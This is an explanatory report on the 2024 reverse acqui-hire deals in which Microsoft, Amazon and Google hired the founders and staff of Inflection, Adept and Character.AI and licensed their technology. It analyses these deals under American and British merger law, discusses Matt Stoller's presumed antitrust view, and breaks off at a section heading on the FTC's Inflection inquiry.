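# Matt Stoller on the Microsoft–Inflection, Amazon–Adept and Google–Character.AI deals

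## The three deals of 2024 and how they were built

Matt Stoller is an American writer on monopoly and antitrust law. He wrote *Goliath* (2019), writes the newsletter BIG and is director of research at the American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group, according to his author pages at American Affairs and the Federalist Society. He previously advised the Senate Budget Committee. He argues that Microsoft, Amazon and Google used the three 2024 deals to take over young AI companies while avoiding the legal checks on mergers.

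In the technology industry, an acqui-hire is the acquisition of a whole firm, assets included, primarily for its employees. According to Competition on the Merits' newsletter essay *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, the word dates from about 2005 and the law professors Coyle and Polsky defined it this way in 2013. In a reverse acqui-hire, nobody buys the company, a contrast Fortune (2024) drew when explaining the Microsoft deal. The large firm instead hires the founders and key staff and pays for a licence to the technology, and the startup continues as a separate business with the remaining staff. All three licences in 2024 were non-exclusive, meaning the startups still owned their technology, could keep using it and could license it to others.

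Coyle does not accept the newer term. He told O'Brien and Parvini of the Associated Press that acqui-hires are usually a face-saving end for a struggling company, whereas Amazon's deal with Adept was "a straight up poach" and clearly a move to avoid antitrust problems.

In a merger review, a competition authority examines whether an acquisition would harm competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice share this work in the United States, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) does it in the United Kingdom. The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act requires companies planning a large acquisition to notify the American authorities and wait before completing it. This premerger notification gives the authorities time to act before the deal closes, because stopping a merger is far easier than separating the companies afterward.

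Three people who had taken part in this new kind of deal told Griffith and Metz, for their New York Times article *New AI deal*, that the big companies wanted to sidestep this scrutiny. Microsoft has denied this. Founders and investors had their own reasons for the deals, chiefly the cost of training AI models.

### Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. The company trained its own large language models and built Pi, a free chatbot that it promoted for its emotional intelligence. Inflection had raised $1.525 billion, according to OODA Loop (2024). About $1.3 billion of that came from a single round in 2023, in which Microsoft took part. Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, noted that Hoffman also sat on Microsoft's board.

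On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that Suleyman and Simonyan were joining it to run its consumer AI work. The fullest public description of the terms is in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the decision that the British authority issued after examining the deal. The arrangement had five parts:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees.
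- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
- It paid separately for a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claim against Microsoft over the hiring.
- It enlarged a line of credit that Inflection already had with it, and removed restrictions on how Inflection could use the money.
- It assigned some of the engineers it had just hired to give Inflection technical support during a transition period.

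The CMA removed the prices and headcounts from the published text, so the figures in circulation come from elsewhere. The accounts agree closely on how many people left. Microsoft's announcement mentioned only "several members" of the team, but the CMA found that almost all of it had moved. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026), a comment in the University of Chicago Law Review, describes nearly all of the seventy employees resigning at the same time. Microsoft told the CMA that each of them had decided individually, that no offer depended on how many others accepted, and that some staff stayed or went to other employers.

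Microsoft paid about $650 million. *When you can't acquire, Ac-Hire?*, by Raines, quotes a report in The Information that most of this was a licence fee. The licence allowed Microsoft to sell Inflection's models through Azure, its cloud service. Inflection then used the fee to pay its investors. Those in the first major round were to receive 1.5 times what they had put in, and those in the $1.3 billion round 1.1 times. The fee therefore paid investors much as the purchase price does in an ordinary takeover, except that the money went through the startup first.

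The $650 million that Microsoft paid cannot have covered all of the reported returns. Those multiples, applied to the $225 million and the $1.3 billion that Inflection had raised, come to almost $1.8 billion, nearly three times Microsoft's fee. Either the reported returns are too high or they included something besides the fee, such as cash that Inflection had not yet spent. Griffith and Metz report that most investors only got their money back, but even that would take more than $650 million if those investors had supplied most of the capital.

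A Microsoft spokesperson said the company paid so much for Inflection's technology to make Inflection's investors whole and to head off lawsuits claiming that departing staff had taken trade secrets, according to *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say* (Garfinkle and Goldman, 2024). Microsoft told the CMA that an outright acquisition was not an option because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for a second one, for Pi's users or for another trademark. In public, it called the arrangement an "organizational update". The licence and the waiver both fit the spokesperson's explanation, but a buyer of the whole company would have needed neither, because it would have owned the secrets and paid the shareholders directly.

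The same day, Inflection announced in *The new Inflection* (2024) that it would shift its focus to custom AI models for commercial customers under a new chief executive, Sean White. Hoffman would stay on the board, and Pi would not change immediately. That August, Inflection announced a limit on how many messages free users could send to Pi, to save computing power. It seems to have since returned to consumer products, though the only evidence is a short, undated summary on TheNote.

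### Amazon and Adept, June 2024

Former OpenAI and Google researchers started Adept in 2022 to build software agents, AI systems that operate ordinary business programs for a user. An agent might pull figures out of documents, put them in a spreadsheet and make slides from them. Adept had raised about $414 million, most of it in a 2023 round that reportedly valued the company at $1 billion or more. But Garfinkle and Goldman report that it had struggled to win major customers. It looked for a partner in several places. Ten days before the Amazon deal, two of their sources said that Adept had signed a term sheet with Microsoft for a deal that was not a standard acquisition. Microsoft replied that it had "zero intent to purchase the company in whole or in part".

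On 28 June 2024 Adept announced that its chief executive, David Luan, was leaving for Amazon with several other co-founders and employees. In a memo published by GeekWire, Rohit Prasad, the head of Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), told staff that Amazon was licensing Adept's agent technology, its family of models that handle images and text, and a few datasets. Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024) adds that the licence was non-exclusive and that Amazon would not disclose the terms.

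Reports of the share of Adept's employees who left range from two thirds to 80%. An Amazon spokesperson gave the lower figure, telling The Verge, in an article reposted by TechYes, that Amazon had hired "close to" 66% of them. *Amazon acquires AI startup one employee at a time* (Raines) gives the higher figure, which matches GeekWire's report that LinkedIn showed around 100 employees and Amazon said around 20 would remain. Both of Amazon's numbers can be right if Adept had about 60 employees at the time. Two thirds is the safer figure, because LinkedIn is an unreliable way to count staff when people are slow to update their profiles, and because Albergotti (2024), in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*, also found that about a third of the staff stayed.

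Amazon paid at least $330 million for the licence, according to Griffith and Metz, and offered another $100 million in retention bonuses to the employees who joined it. Albergotti reported that Adept would receive about $25 million, while its investors would roughly recover their $414 million. Adept's co-founders did not want their backers to lose money, so they arranged the repayment out of Amazon's funds, and Luan oversaw it. Amazon did not pay the investors directly, and Adept's owners stayed the same.

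Amazon said it did not consider this an acquisition because it was not interested in owning Adept's business and technology. Albergotti finds this plausible, reasoning that Amazon wanted only the people and could have hired the best of them with large bonuses, leaving the investors with nothing. But Albergotti may understate the importance of the licence. Amazon intended to use the licensed technology, which "will accelerate our roadmap" for building agents, according to Prasad's memo to staff.

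Adept's head of engineering, Zach Brock, took over the smaller company, which dropped its plan to develop general intelligence and kept working on agents for businesses. Adept said that pursuing both would have required a great deal of attention to raising money for new models. Luan, one of the founders, said in TechCrunch's *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire* that he did not want to run a company that sold only small models to businesses, and that he thought each of the remaining research problems would need computing clusters costing tens of billions of dollars.

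### Google and Character.AI, August 2024

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on chatbots at Google and left because, they said, the company moved too slowly. In 2021 they founded Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play real or fictional characters. It had raised $193 million, according to *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024), and its investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

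On 2 August 2024 the two founders announced their return to Google. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that 30 members of the research team went with them, out of roughly 130 employees; Griffith and Metz say roughly 20% of the staff did. Character.AI said that most of its people would stay. Google received a non-exclusive licence to the startup's current language models, and Shazeer called the arrangement a "non-exclusive Google licensing agreement" in a statement to CRN (*Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*). Google's spokesperson said it was "particularly thrilled" to have Shazeer back "along with a small number of his colleagues".

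Griffith and Metz, writing within days of the announcement, reported a price of $3 billion for Google's Character.AI licence. Kruppa and Thomas (2024) later put it at $2.7 billion in *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius*, a Wall Street Journal report, and wrote that Shazeer's return to Google was a condition of the deal. Fortune (2026) also gives the lower figure. About $2.5 billion was to go on buying out Character.AI's shareholders at $88 a share. That was about 2.5 times the price in the 2023 round, which is consistent with the company's $1 billion valuation in that round. Shazeer, who owned between 30% and 40% of the company, stood to net $750 million to $1 billion.

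The staff numbers don't show how Google's deal differed from Amazon's for investors. Adept's investors got their money back, and the company's ownership did not change. Character.AI's investors made a large profit and left, and the startup continued without them, although Google did not become its owner.

Griffith and Metz write that employees who stay behind after such deals do not share in the proceeds, and that some Silicon Valley investors disliked the deals for that reason. Character.AI was at least a partial exception. Its leaders reportedly told staff that unvested stock options would continue to vest at $88 a share until the end of July 2026, paid from a fund financed by the licence fee. *The Excuses Change, the Hackquisitions Remain the Same*, by Siegler, quotes this report from The Information.

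Dominic Perella, Character.AI's general counsel, became interim chief executive. The company kept its chatbots but planned to rely more on other developers' models. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that it was giving up model development altogether, but in the part of the announcement that Willison (2024) reproduces, the company describes using third-party models "alongside our own". Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini, Google's main AI model.

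### The deals compared

| | Microsoft–Inflection | Amazon–Adept | Google–Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital raised | $1.525 billion | about $414 million | $193 million |
| Staff who left | nearly all of about 70 | two thirds to 80% | 20–25% of about 130 |
| Reported payment | about $650 million | at least $330 million, plus $100 million in bonuses | $2.7–3 billion |
| Investors received | 1.1 to 1.5 times their money | roughly their money back | about 2.5 times their money |
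| Remaining business | custom models for companies | agents for companies | character chatbots |

Siegler, who calls such deals "hackquisitions", points out that each startup announced a change of plan along with the departures. Inflection moved away from consumers, Adept from general intelligence and Character.AI from reliance on its own models. Siegler reads these changes as cover that let the founders say they were leaving to continue their original work. The startups could equally have changed plans because they could no longer afford to train models against much richer rivals, and Adept had said something similar.

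The size of the payment was unrelated to the share of staff who moved. Google paid the most and took the smallest share. Fridman argues that the Inflection deal had nearly the same competitive effect as a traditional acquisition. That argument relies on an exodus that left the startup with new leadership, a new direction and hardly any of its old staff. Character.AI lost its founders and much of its research talent, but about a hundred people stayed to run the same product for the same users.

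## Stoller's argument that the deals are mergers in all but name

No article, interview or post by Stoller about the Inflection, Adept or Character.AI deal has come to light. The idea that he regards them as disguised mergers is therefore an inference from his general views on monopoly. The people who have made the case in detail are senators, scholars and other campaigners. It has four steps:

1. The buyer gets what a purchase of the startup would have given it. Stoller has no known statement on this.
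2. The buyer chose the form of the deal to avoid merger review. He has no known statement on this either.
3. The deal removes a possible rival and strengthens a dominant firm. His writing on large technology companies implies this, without mentioning these startups.
4. The authorities can and should treat the deal as a merger. His writing implies that they should, but not that existing law lets them.

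### Stoller's view of mergers

In *Goliath*, a history of the American politics of monopoly, Stoller argues that concentrated private power threatens democracy. He blames both main parties for no longer fighting it from the 1970s onward, when judges and officials began to ask mainly whether a merger would hurt consumers, usually through higher prices. That test offers little protection to a startup like Inflection, whose chatbot was free and had a small share of users. If the harm is a dominant firm's growing control over a new industry, the startup's current size matters much less, and so does whether the buyer took shares, assets or staff.

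In October 2020 a House antitrust subcommittee published a report on its sixteen-month investigation of Apple, Google, Facebook and Amazon. Stoller called the report "remarkable and historic" in *Congress Gets Ready to Smash Big Tech Monopolies*. The subcommittee counted more than 500 companies that the four had bought since 1998 and found that the American authorities had blocked none of the purchases. It proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that a dominant platform would have to show that an acquisition served the public interest. But a stricter rule for acquisitions gives companies more reason to use deals that do not count as acquisitions, unless the rule covers those too.

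Stoller's support for banning non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival, makes the case against the 2024 deals harder to argue. On 25 April 2024, five weeks after the Inflection deal, he wrote in *BIG* that the FTC's new ban on such agreements was among the achievements of "an extraordinary week". A federal court threw out the ban that August. Anyone who wants engineers to be free to change employers needs a reason to object when seventy of them do it at once. One possible reason, though not one Stoller is known to have given, is that money passed between the companies. An employer that recruits from a rival normally pays the rival nothing, but Microsoft paid Inflection hundreds of millions of dollars.

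### What the buyers got, and why they did not buy

The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group where Stoller was once a fellow, called the Inflection deal "by almost any standard, a de facto acquisition". It added that an open purchase would have attracted attention from authorities in the United States and Europe.

Microsoft got less than it would have by buying Inflection, since its licence was non-exclusive and Inflection kept Pi. The lack of exclusivity matters less the faster the models go out of date. A language model loses most of its commercial value within a year or two unless someone trains a successor, and the people who could have trained one had gone to Microsoft. Google left far more value behind at Character.AI, because the startup kept a popular product and most of its employees.

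Critics and defenders of the deals largely agree on the motive. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal told the FTC and the Justice Department in early 2026 that the practice "appears to be a tactic to evade antitrust scrutiny". A July 2024 U.S. Senate letter requesting an investigation of Amazon and Adept said more cautiously that such deals "could skirt" scrutiny. The law firm Foley & Lardner, which blames the authorities for the situation, also describes the new deals as designed to get around a "regulatory shutdown".

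This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these observers all infer the motive from how the deals were structured. The companies' internal documents would be better evidence. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its deal with the chip designer Groq to avoid review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*).

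Besides avoiding merger review, this form of deal may appeal to companies because a merger normally requires a vote of the startup's stockholders. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* reports that two former Groq stockholders have sued the company's directors in Delaware, alleging that they handed its technology and engineers to Nvidia without a vote and without trying to get the best price. If the stockholders are right, the form of the deal also weakened the position of Groq's investors.

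### Whether the deals removed rivals

Kazimirov (2025) tests the claim about competition most directly, through case studies of all three startups in *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, a paper for the American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement. In a cooptive acquisition, a dominant firm takes over a company that might have disrupted its business and uses the company's technology for its own purposes. Kazimirov argues that large technology companies have responded to the threat from new AI developers by forming partnerships with the leading ones and absorbing the smaller ones through "quasi-mergers". To see whether the three deals fit this pattern, Kazimirov compares how each startup's people and technology were used before and after its deal.

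| Startup | Before the deal | At the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | its own models and a consumer chatbot | Suleyman ran Microsoft's consumer AI, including Copilot |
| Adept | agents that operate business software | Luan led a lab that released Nova Act, a web-browsing agent, in 2025 |
| Character.AI | its own models and character chatbots | Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini |

None of the three buyers made a "killer acquisition", in which a firm buys a potential competitor to shut its project down. Amazon, for example, released a product of the same general kind that Adept had been building. The deals could still have done harm through cooption, because in each case the founders went on to strengthen the buyer's own AI products.

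It also fits a more innocent explanation, in which the founders continued their work at a company that could afford the computing power. Choosing between the two explanations requires knowing what the startups would have done without the deals, which a before-and-after comparison cannot show. Adept and Inflection look like doubtful rivals. Adept had struggled to win large customers, and even the Open Markets Institute called Inflection "flagging". Character.AI had a popular product and could plausibly have remained a serious developer of models. But Google had no comparable companion chatbot, so any lost competition was mostly in the underlying models and for the researchers needed to build them.

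Kazimirov wrote in ProMarket in 2026 that only Character.AI had stayed afloat, and compared the deals to a captain and officers leaving a ship with all its supplies. Inflection still exists, so "afloat" must mean more than survival. Character.AI did best and had lost the smallest share of its staff, which fits the idea that the departures did the damage. But it also had the most popular product to begin with, and three cases are too few to separate the two causes.

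A later deal offers clearer evidence of disruption. In June 2025 Meta hired top staff from Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, and took a large minority stake in it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, Google, which had been Scale's biggest customer, and OpenAI then ended their contracts because they feared that their confidential information would reach Meta. The deal left the industry with one fewer independent supplier. None of the three startups in the 2024 deals was such a supplier, so the episode does not strengthen the case against those deals.

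A company that hires a team able to build language models depends less on a partner such as OpenAI, which complicates the argument about rivals. Microsoft released its own large language model in 2025, so the Inflection deal may have added a competitor at the top of the market while weakening one lower down. Kazimirov therefore proposes that each time a buyer absorbs a developer, it should have to loosen its control over the AI companies whose models it has been relying on.

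The proposal also avoids the practical problem that an authority cannot order engineers to return to a former employer the way it can order a company to sell a subsidiary. In an earlier ProMarket article, Kazimirov suggested bringing the deals within merger law either by treating the engineers as assets that the startup had sold or by adapting a doctrine that courts use to look past the form of a transaction. In the same article, Kazimirov urged the authorities to concentrate on the riskiest deals and to consider whether the startup could survive afterward.

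### Whether strict enforcement produced the deals

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has blamed strict merger enforcement for these deals and for leaving ordinary employees worse off. Foley & Lardner describe how this could have happened. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, demanded records of large technology companies' small past acquisitions, and from early 2021 those companies were "frozen out" of buying startups. New AI companies then had no buyers and struggled to raise more money, until Microsoft found another way to pay for one.

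The chronology is wrong in places. The FTC demanded those records in February 2020, sixteen months before Khan became chair. The large companies also kept buying: Amazon acquired the film studio MGM in 2022 and the clinic chain One Medical in 2023, and Microsoft completed its $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in October 2023. But the Activision purchase took 21 months, and in January 2024 Amazon abandoned its purchase of the robot maker iRobot because it expected European regulators to refuse approval. An AI startup that is running short of money cannot easily wait that long for an uncertain answer. Enforcement probably pushed companies toward licences and hiring, even though it had not stopped acquisitions altogether.

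It cannot have been the only cause. Khan left the FTC in early 2025, and Warren and colleagues count at least three more such deals since their first warning, including Meta's with Scale AI and Google's with the coding startup Windsurf. A defender of the objection could answer that Khan's successor kept the merger guidelines issued under her, so companies had little reason to expect easier treatment.

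The evidence on employees is mixed. The day after the Windsurf deal, Walker (2025) answered the title question of *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* with "Maybe!" Two days later another AI company, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf and said every employee would share in the proceeds. Character.AI's leaders had promised to pay the remaining staff for their stock options. So how employees fare depends heavily on what the founders negotiate for them.

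An ordinary purchase also may not have paid the employees more. Investors in startups usually have the right to get their money back before employees' shares are worth anything, and both Inflection and Adept had raised more than the reported price of their deals. At those prices, an ordinary purchase would have left the employees' shares with little or no value. The objection is stronger where the price was high, as it was for Windsurf and Character.AI.

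Stoller is not known to have replied to Thompson. The best published answer comes from the Federation of American Scientists, which accepts that employees are harmed but treats this as an argument against the deals themselves. It argues that people join startups partly for the chance of a large payout, and that deals that concentrate the gains at the top weaken that incentive. On this view the remedy is to police the deals, whereas Thompson's objection is more a reason to make ordinary acquisitions easier.

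The better remedy for employees depends on what buyers would do if they could no longer avoid review by hiring the founders and licensing the technology. Some would buy the whole company, and its staff would at least be part of the sale. Others might recruit the best engineers one by one and pay the startup nothing, as Albergotti thought Amazon could have done with Adept. In that case the remaining employees and the investors would be worse off than under the deal.

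## Whether merger law covers a deal in which no company is bought

The claim that these deals circumvented merger law could mean either that the companies should have notified the government in advance or that the deals were unlawful. American law treats these questions separately. According to the practice guide Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the HSR Act governs notification, while Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. A company can break the HSR Act by failing to report a purchase that does not harm competition, and a purchase too small to report can still violate Section 7. But both laws apply only to acquisitions, broadly of shares or assets. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google acquired neither, they did not have to report the deals, and the authorities cannot challenge them under Section 7.

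### Whether the companies had to file

The HSR Act covers purchases of voting shares, of assets, and of controlling interests in unincorporated businesses such as partnerships. From 6 March 2024, the minimum deal value was $119.5 million. The duty to file also depended on the two companies' sales and assets, but only for deals worth up to $478 million. The value of an asset purchase is the price or the fair market value, whichever is greater. Companies that file normally have to wait 30 days before closing, and longer if the authorities ask for more information.

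Microsoft announced the Inflection deal thirteen days after the new threshold took effect. Its $650 million was more than five times the minimum and well above $478 million. But a buyer has to file only if its payment buys something the Act covers, and the known terms gave Microsoft no shares in Inflection. The larger line of credit was a loan and the waiver was a promise not to sue, so only the licence and the team might be covered. The American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* gives the usual reading that the buyer in such a deal obtains talent, which is neither stock nor an asset, and so has nothing to file.

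An exclusive licence comes close to a sale, because the owner gives up the right to license the technology to anyone else. In their 2017 guidelines on intellectual property, the FTC and the Justice Department wrote that they would analyse exclusive licences as mergers, along with licences that are non-exclusive on paper but exclusive in practice. Fridman considers using this against Microsoft. If Inflection had stopped using its own technology after the deal, a court might infer that Microsoft was now the real owner. The facts don't fit this argument well, because Inflection kept Pi running and said it would sell custom models to businesses. Fridman expects the approach to fail in any case. Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver, and if the authorities began to examine such licences, the next buyer could put more of the money into the waiver.

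An FTC rule for drug patents, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2015, treats a transfer of patent rights as an acquisition of assets even if the owner keeps a limited right to manufacture the drug for the licensee. Fridman concludes that a transfer need not be exclusive to count. That seems too broad, because an owner that may only manufacture for its licensee cannot supply the drug to anyone else, whereas Inflection remained free to license its models to Microsoft's competitors. The ruling is more useful as support for writing a rule for a single industry when that industry's deals have changed, which the FTC might try for AI. But the court deferred to the agency's reading of the statute, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in June 2024.

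Under another FTC rule, the authorities must disregard any device that companies use to avoid filing and look at the substance of the transaction. The FTC relied on it in 2019 against Canon and Toshiba. Toshiba, which was selling a subsidiary to Canon, sold the voting shares to a specially created third company for $900, while Canon paid $6 billion for a single non-voting share and waited to take full control. The two companies settled for $5 million. That transaction was in substance an ordinary purchase of a company. In substance, the Inflection deal still involves only a team, its knowledge and a licence, and the rule does not make those assets if they were not assets already.

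It also requires that the companies' purpose was to avoid filing, which is disputed. Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* that the FTC's top antitrust official thought the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting. Competition on the Merits says "unequivocally yes", most of the companies would have chosen the same structure even if there had been no filing to avoid, because it is fast. Some of that speed has nothing to do with antitrust, since the buyer has no merger agreement to negotiate and does not take on the startup's liabilities. But the newsletter acknowledges that some of it comes from skipping the waiting period, and a company that chooses the structure for that reason is also avoiding the filing.

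Character.AI is a harder case for an approach based on substance, because most of its staff stayed. The $2.5 billion buyout of its shareholders may matter more than its headcount. If Character.AI used the licence fee to buy back its own shares, Google acquired none of them and the buyout created no duty to file. However, Hutchinson (2026) writes in *The Rise of the Pracquisition* that Google also invested directly in the company, but gives no amount. If Google bought voting shares worth more than $119.5 million, it would ordinarily have had to report the purchase, however few employees moved. If it bought convertible securities, it would not have had to file until it converted them into voting shares.

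### Whether a team's knowledge is an asset

As passed in 1914, Section 7 of the Clayton Act covered only purchases of shares, so a company could avoid it by buying a competitor's assets instead. Congress closed that gap in 1950, and Section 7 now applies to the acquisition of "the whole or any part" of another company's assets. So Google could not defend the Character.AI deal merely by pointing to the hundred or so employees who stayed. The authorities would still have to identify which assets Google acquired.

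Fridman proposes that the asset acquired in these deals is know-how, together with what the law calls business information. The argument concerns the HSR Act, but it draws on cases about Section 7 and would help the authorities under both laws. Fridman leaves open whether the deals harmed competition. When the authorities allow a merger only if the companies sell part of the business, the resulting order lists the assets to be sold. Several such orders include know-how, and one, from a 2019 case involving the distributor US Foods, defined business information to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees". In some of these cases, the companies had agreed to the orders and assured the court that they could carry out the sales. Fridman reasons that if one company can sell its know-how, another can acquire it.

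Some older authority also supports applying merger law to deals in which no company is bought. In 1990 an FTC official agreed that a purchase of intangible assets alone, including trade secrets and know-how, fell within the HSR Act. A federal court in New York held in 1960 that "acquire" and "assets" in Section 7 are "generic, imprecise terms" and that the test is practical. Another court ruled in 1981 that a patent is an asset under Section 7.

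None of this deals with knowledge that moved only because employees changed jobs. A company that sells its know-how under an order hands over something it controls, usually along with records, equipment or customers, whereas an engineer's general skill belongs to the engineer, whom any employer may hire. Fridman concedes that no order has listed employees as assets, and does not claim that a transfer of employees is an acquisition by itself. On this argument, the large payment to the startup makes the difference because it shows that the buyer received more than labour.

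Fridman argues that the payments were too large for ordinary licences, noting that AI licensing deals since 2020 have cost between $500,000 and $50 million a year. But those licences were for data, as Fridman acknowledges, so their prices are little guide to the price of a language model. The waiver is better evidence, because Microsoft said it paid partly because of the risk of trade-secret claims. Trade secrets belong to the company, so Microsoft's explanation implies that Inflection owned some of the knowledge its departing employees would take with them.

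The director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition has suggested a more direct route, which is to treat people as "assets" under the HSR Act, according to *Acquihires and Labor Markets* (McKee and Alhorr, 2026), a report on a panel of antitrust specialists. Ryan Quillian, a lawyer on the panel who used to work at the FTC, objected that under Section 6 of the Clayton Act, human labour is not a commodity. Congress wrote Section 6 to protect trade unions from antitrust suits, so it may not settle what counts as an asset in a merger. Fridman's version avoids the problem by treating the knowledge as the asset and the employees as the means of moving it.

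A rule based on know-how could catch a great deal of ordinary recruitment, and Fridman proposes three factors to keep it narrow:

- The amount paid, whatever the companies call it. The authorities might set a higher threshold for these deals than for other acquisitions.
- The share of staff who move, how important they are, and whether those who stay can still compete.
- Whether the buyer takes over the startup's earlier work, especially if it also obtains the necessary technology and the startup turns to something else.

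Inflection meets all three factors. Adept meets the first two, but it kept working on agents while Amazon started building its own, so it is less clear that Amazon took its place. Character.AI meets only the first with any certainty. Fridman would still not exclude it, and opposes any minimum percentage of staff, because a company that pays billions for a handful of people presumably finds them very valuable. This weakens the limits the factors are supposed to provide, because if a high enough price can make up for a small transfer of staff, the result depends almost entirely on how much the buyer paid.

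### Whether the authorities could prove harm

Even if a deal counts as an acquisition, the government would still have to prove it unlawful. According to Kazimirov, that means defining a market, showing a reasonable probability of harm and showing that the deal caused it. The market is uncertain because people use language models partly in place of search engines and partly alongside them, so it is unclear whether a startup like Inflection competed with Microsoft's and Google's older businesses or only with their new ones.

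The law allows for some uncertainty. The National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the chief legal officers of the American states, stresses that Section 7 concerns probable effects. In a 1974 case the Supreme Court found that a coal company's past production exaggerated its strength, because it had few uncommitted reserves left to sell. The association argues that a startup may be the reverse, with small sales that understate its future strength. In 2023 an appeals court accepted that the research and development of cancer tests was a market, although only one company had begun to sell a test. That ruling would help a challenge to a deal with a company like Adept, which was competing to develop a product before it had many customers. But in both cases one company had clearly acquired another.

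Kazimirov considers the Character.AI deal the riskiest for competition, followed by Inflection and then Adept. Google already had competing models and paid a modest premium, whereas Amazon, according to Kazimirov, had not yet released a large general-purpose model. Kazimirov overlooks Titan, a family of models that Amazon had offered through its cloud service since 2023. The ranking still presents a problem for the authorities, because a successful case would need a deal that both resembles an acquisition and harmed competition. Inflection most resembles an acquisition, but Kazimirov thinks Character.AI is more likely to have harmed competition.

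The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group sceptical of stronger antitrust enforcement, thinks such a case would rarely succeed. *Acquihires and Antitrust*, published on the center's blog, Truth on the Market, argues that the effects of talent transfers are too short-lived for Section 7, because employees can leave and competitors can hire them. Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School, a panellist in McKee and Alhorr's report, said that acqui-hired employees are about 25% more likely to leave in a given year than those hired directly. Fridman cites a 2026 study that found lower turnover when a company hires a whole team. The two findings may not conflict, since members of such a team could leave less often than other acqui-hired staff but more often than ordinary recruits.

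Hannah Pittock argues in ProMarket that competition suffers when the startup stops making independent decisions, and that a few engineers leaving Microsoft two years later would not recreate Inflection. Antitrust law normally treats hiring leniently, as the purchase of an input like steel. Pittock thinks this is a mistake in AI, where the research team may be the competitor. A merger review could repeat the mistake if the authority still regarded the engineers as an input. But her argument depends on a good team being able to readily buy the computing power it needs. A team without that power is not much of a competitor, and David Luan's estimate of the cost suggests that Adept's team could not readily buy it.

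The authorities have also worried about talent hoarding. FTC commissioner Mark Meador, quoted by the law firm Torys (2026), fears that companies may hire people mainly "to preempt rivals from accessing" them. Competition on the Merits replies that this may waste talent without reducing competition, and that antitrust law covers only losses from reduced competition. The reply is persuasive where other companies could have made their own offers, but less persuasive if the buyer is hiring a direct competitor's whole research team.

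### What "circumvent" could mean

If Fridman is right about know-how, Microsoft acquired assets worth far more than the threshold and broke the law by not reporting them. Fridman does not go that far, but calls the companies' conduct a gamble they "may well lose" and urges the authorities to clarify the rules. According to the consultancy ML Strategies, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson raised the possibility of further guidance on these deals in February 2026. It would be hard to justify penalising companies for following the usual reading in 2024 if the authorities themselves thought the rules needed explaining. Stoller's view that enforcers should act against the largest technology companies does not depend on proving that any company unlawfully failed to report a deal.

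Hutchinson treats the deals as a workaround that succeeds because antitrust law focuses on who gains legal control of a business. Whoever gained control usually gained the business's economic value too, but the new deals separate the two. This focus on control describes the authorities' usual practice better than it describes Section 7, which has covered purchases of part of a company's assets since 1950. "Circumvent" here means to use a gap lawfully, as companies did when they bought assets to avoid the original Clayton Act. Hutchinson warns that the practice could "neuter" premerger review. Truth on the Market also identifies a gap, but argues that the law leaves these deals alone for good reason.

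Competition on the Merits argues that these deals do not escape the antitrust authorities. The FTC and the Justice Department regularly examine deals that nobody had to report, such as small hospital mergers, and can sue after a deal has closed. So the companies avoid only the filing and the wait. The newsletter's own account suggests that this is a considerable advantage, because courts tend to want evidence of actual harm once a deal has closed, although Section 7 requires only a probability of harm. The newsletter cites the FTC's suit against Meta as proof that the authorities challenge old deals. But the FTC brought that suit as a monopolisation case, years after Meta had bought Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost because the court found that the market had changed by the time of the trial.

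Stoller also suggests that a reverse acqui-hire should be easier to undo than a merger, since the companies have combined no physical assets. This overlooks the fact that no court can order the engineers back to Inflection. When a deal's main value lies in the team, the authorities may be able to preserve the startup as it was only before the team moves.

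## What the American and British authorities did

American authorities are known to have opened three inquiries into the 2024 deals, and British authorities one. Only the British inquiry has a published result. The Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection counted as a merger under UK law, and then cleared it. Most of what is known about the American inquiries comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

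| Deal | Authority | How the inquiry became public | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | FTC | press reports, June 2024 | no outcome known |
| Microsoft–Inflection | CMA | official notice, July 2024 | clearance, September 2024 |
| Amazon–Adept | FTC | press reports, July 2024 | no outcome known |
| Google–Character.AI | DOJ | press report, May 2025 | no outcome known |
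| Nvidia–Groq (December 2025) | DOJ | press reports, September 2026 | open in September 2026 |

### The FTC and the Inflection deal

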